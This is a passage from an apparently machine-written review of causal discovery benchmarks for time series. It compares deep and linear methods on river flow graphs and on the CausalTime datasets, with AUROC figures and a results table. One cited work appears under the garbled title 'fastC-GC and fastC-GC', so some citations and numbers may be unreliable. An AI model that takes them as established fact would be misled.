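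The comparison slightly favors the linear methods. Stein and colleagues chose the best settings for each method using the true graph, but they tried many combinations of settings for the linear methods and only one for CDMI. CDMI's deficit of 0.03 is small enough that better tuning might remove it.

### What training on other rivers adds

Pretrained networks improved after further training on similar data. Stein and colleagues further trained a recurrent version of the 2024 network on data from Bavarian rivers and their graph, then tested it on river data from eastern Germany. Its accuracy rose on every collection, and on half of them it beat the best of the other methods.

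PTCD was also trained further on Bavarian records. It scored 0.85 against 0.78 for linear Granger analysis, which means it ranked about a third fewer pairs of true and false arrows in the wrong order. This is the largest advantage for a deep method on these rivers. The lead averaged 0.10 on single chains of stations and was nearly as large where a confounder was hidden. Part of the lead may come from the simulated interventions in PTCD's pretraining. The researchers changed a value, let the effects spread and trained the network to find the altered stretch. Without these interventions, PTCD's average fell to 0.81.

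The scores that Ouyang and colleagues list for the linear methods match the earlier study's, so they are not a second measurement. The 2024 transformer's rise from 0.64 to 0.80 probably reflects additional training on Bavaria too.

We can't tell from a better score alone whether such training taught the network more about causes or only more about rivers. Rivers rarely split, and only 26 of the 666 eastern stations feed more than one other station. Flow also tends to grow downstream. The recurrent network that Stein and colleagues selected received the flows without rescaling, so it could have learned that the larger series is usually the effect, a rule that wouldn't help with hospital records. An analyst could test for this by rescaling every series to the same average and running the network again.

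### How far the river graph can be trusted

Ruiz, Arana-Catania and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoCause* that the river map omits shared rainfall, snowmelt and reservoir operation, so a link outside the map counts as an error even if it reflects a genuine connection. An arrow that reflects only shared rainfall is rightly counted as an error. But if an operator releases water from an upstream reservoir whenever a downstream gauge runs low, the lower river does affect the upper one, and the benchmark penalises a method for finding that link.

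Agreement between methods does not guarantee that a link is correct. Ruiz and colleagues ran four methods on 145 data sets. On simulated data, links supported by a majority of the methods were more often correct than links from a single method, but this was not the case for Bavarian rivers. Methods that share a weakness, such as sensitivity to common rainfall, can agree on the same false arrow.

*fastC-GC and fastC-GC* (2026) uses the map only as geographic context. Across ten groups of five stations, eight methods drew an average of 6.5 to 12.2 arrows per group, although the map of such a group typically has about four. A method can have a high AUROC because it ranks the arrows well and still draw too many, which is a problem for users who need a definite graph.

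Results on larger groups vary. In tests with 10 and 20 stations, *SC3D* (2026) reports that neural Granger networks, the 2019 framework and DYNOTEARS all became much less accurate as the graph grew. *GRACE* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.986 for its own method, but this was on a single chain of 12 stations along the Elbe.

### Realistic data with a chosen graph

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2023) took a different approach to realism in *CausalTime*. They began with air pollution at 36 Chinese stations, traffic at 20 sensors near San Francisco and 20 measurements from intensive-care patients. For each dataset, they trained a network to forecast every series from all the series in the set, then chose a graph. The arrows depend on the distance between sensors for pollution and traffic, while those for the patients come from DeepSHAP, a method that divides a network's output among its inputs.

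The researchers then generated new series from the trained network. Each value is the sum of random noise, a part computed from the chosen causes, and a residual, which is what the full network would have added by using the other series. They state that choosing the graph is not causal discovery and may not reveal the real causes.

The generated data look real. A classifier trained to distinguish them from the original records had an AUROC within 0.06 of chance. When the researchers generated data without the residual, the AUROC rose to about 0.86, so much of the realism comes from influences outside the chosen graph. The benchmark treats each residual as an additional series and leaves it out of the scoring. It counts a direct arrow from one of the other series to the target as an error, even though that series does affect the target through the residual.

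Cheng and colleagues tested nine methods. The table shows the AUROC of six.

| Method | Air quality | Traffic | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUTS+ | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Latent convergent cross mapping | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Economy recurrent units | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Neural Granger networks | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 2019 framework | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| PCMCI | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

The best deep methods clearly outperformed PCMCI, the only method here without a neural network. CUTS+ beat it by 0.37 on air quality, 0.08 on traffic and 0.12 on the medical data. The 2019 framework did worse than PCMCI on all three datasets. Later networks, including Mask2Cause, have raised some of these scores, but traffic remains difficult for all of them.

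The ranking does not hold on river data. CUTS+ scored 0.89 on generated air quality data but 0.56 on measured river flows, where linear Granger analysis scored 0.78. Different tuning may explain part of that reversal. The data may explain more, since a neural network generated the CausalTime series and its equations may be easier for other neural networks to fit. Cheng and colleagues did not include plain linear Granger analysis, the strongest simple method on the rivers, so their results cannot show how much it would have reduced the deep methods' lead.
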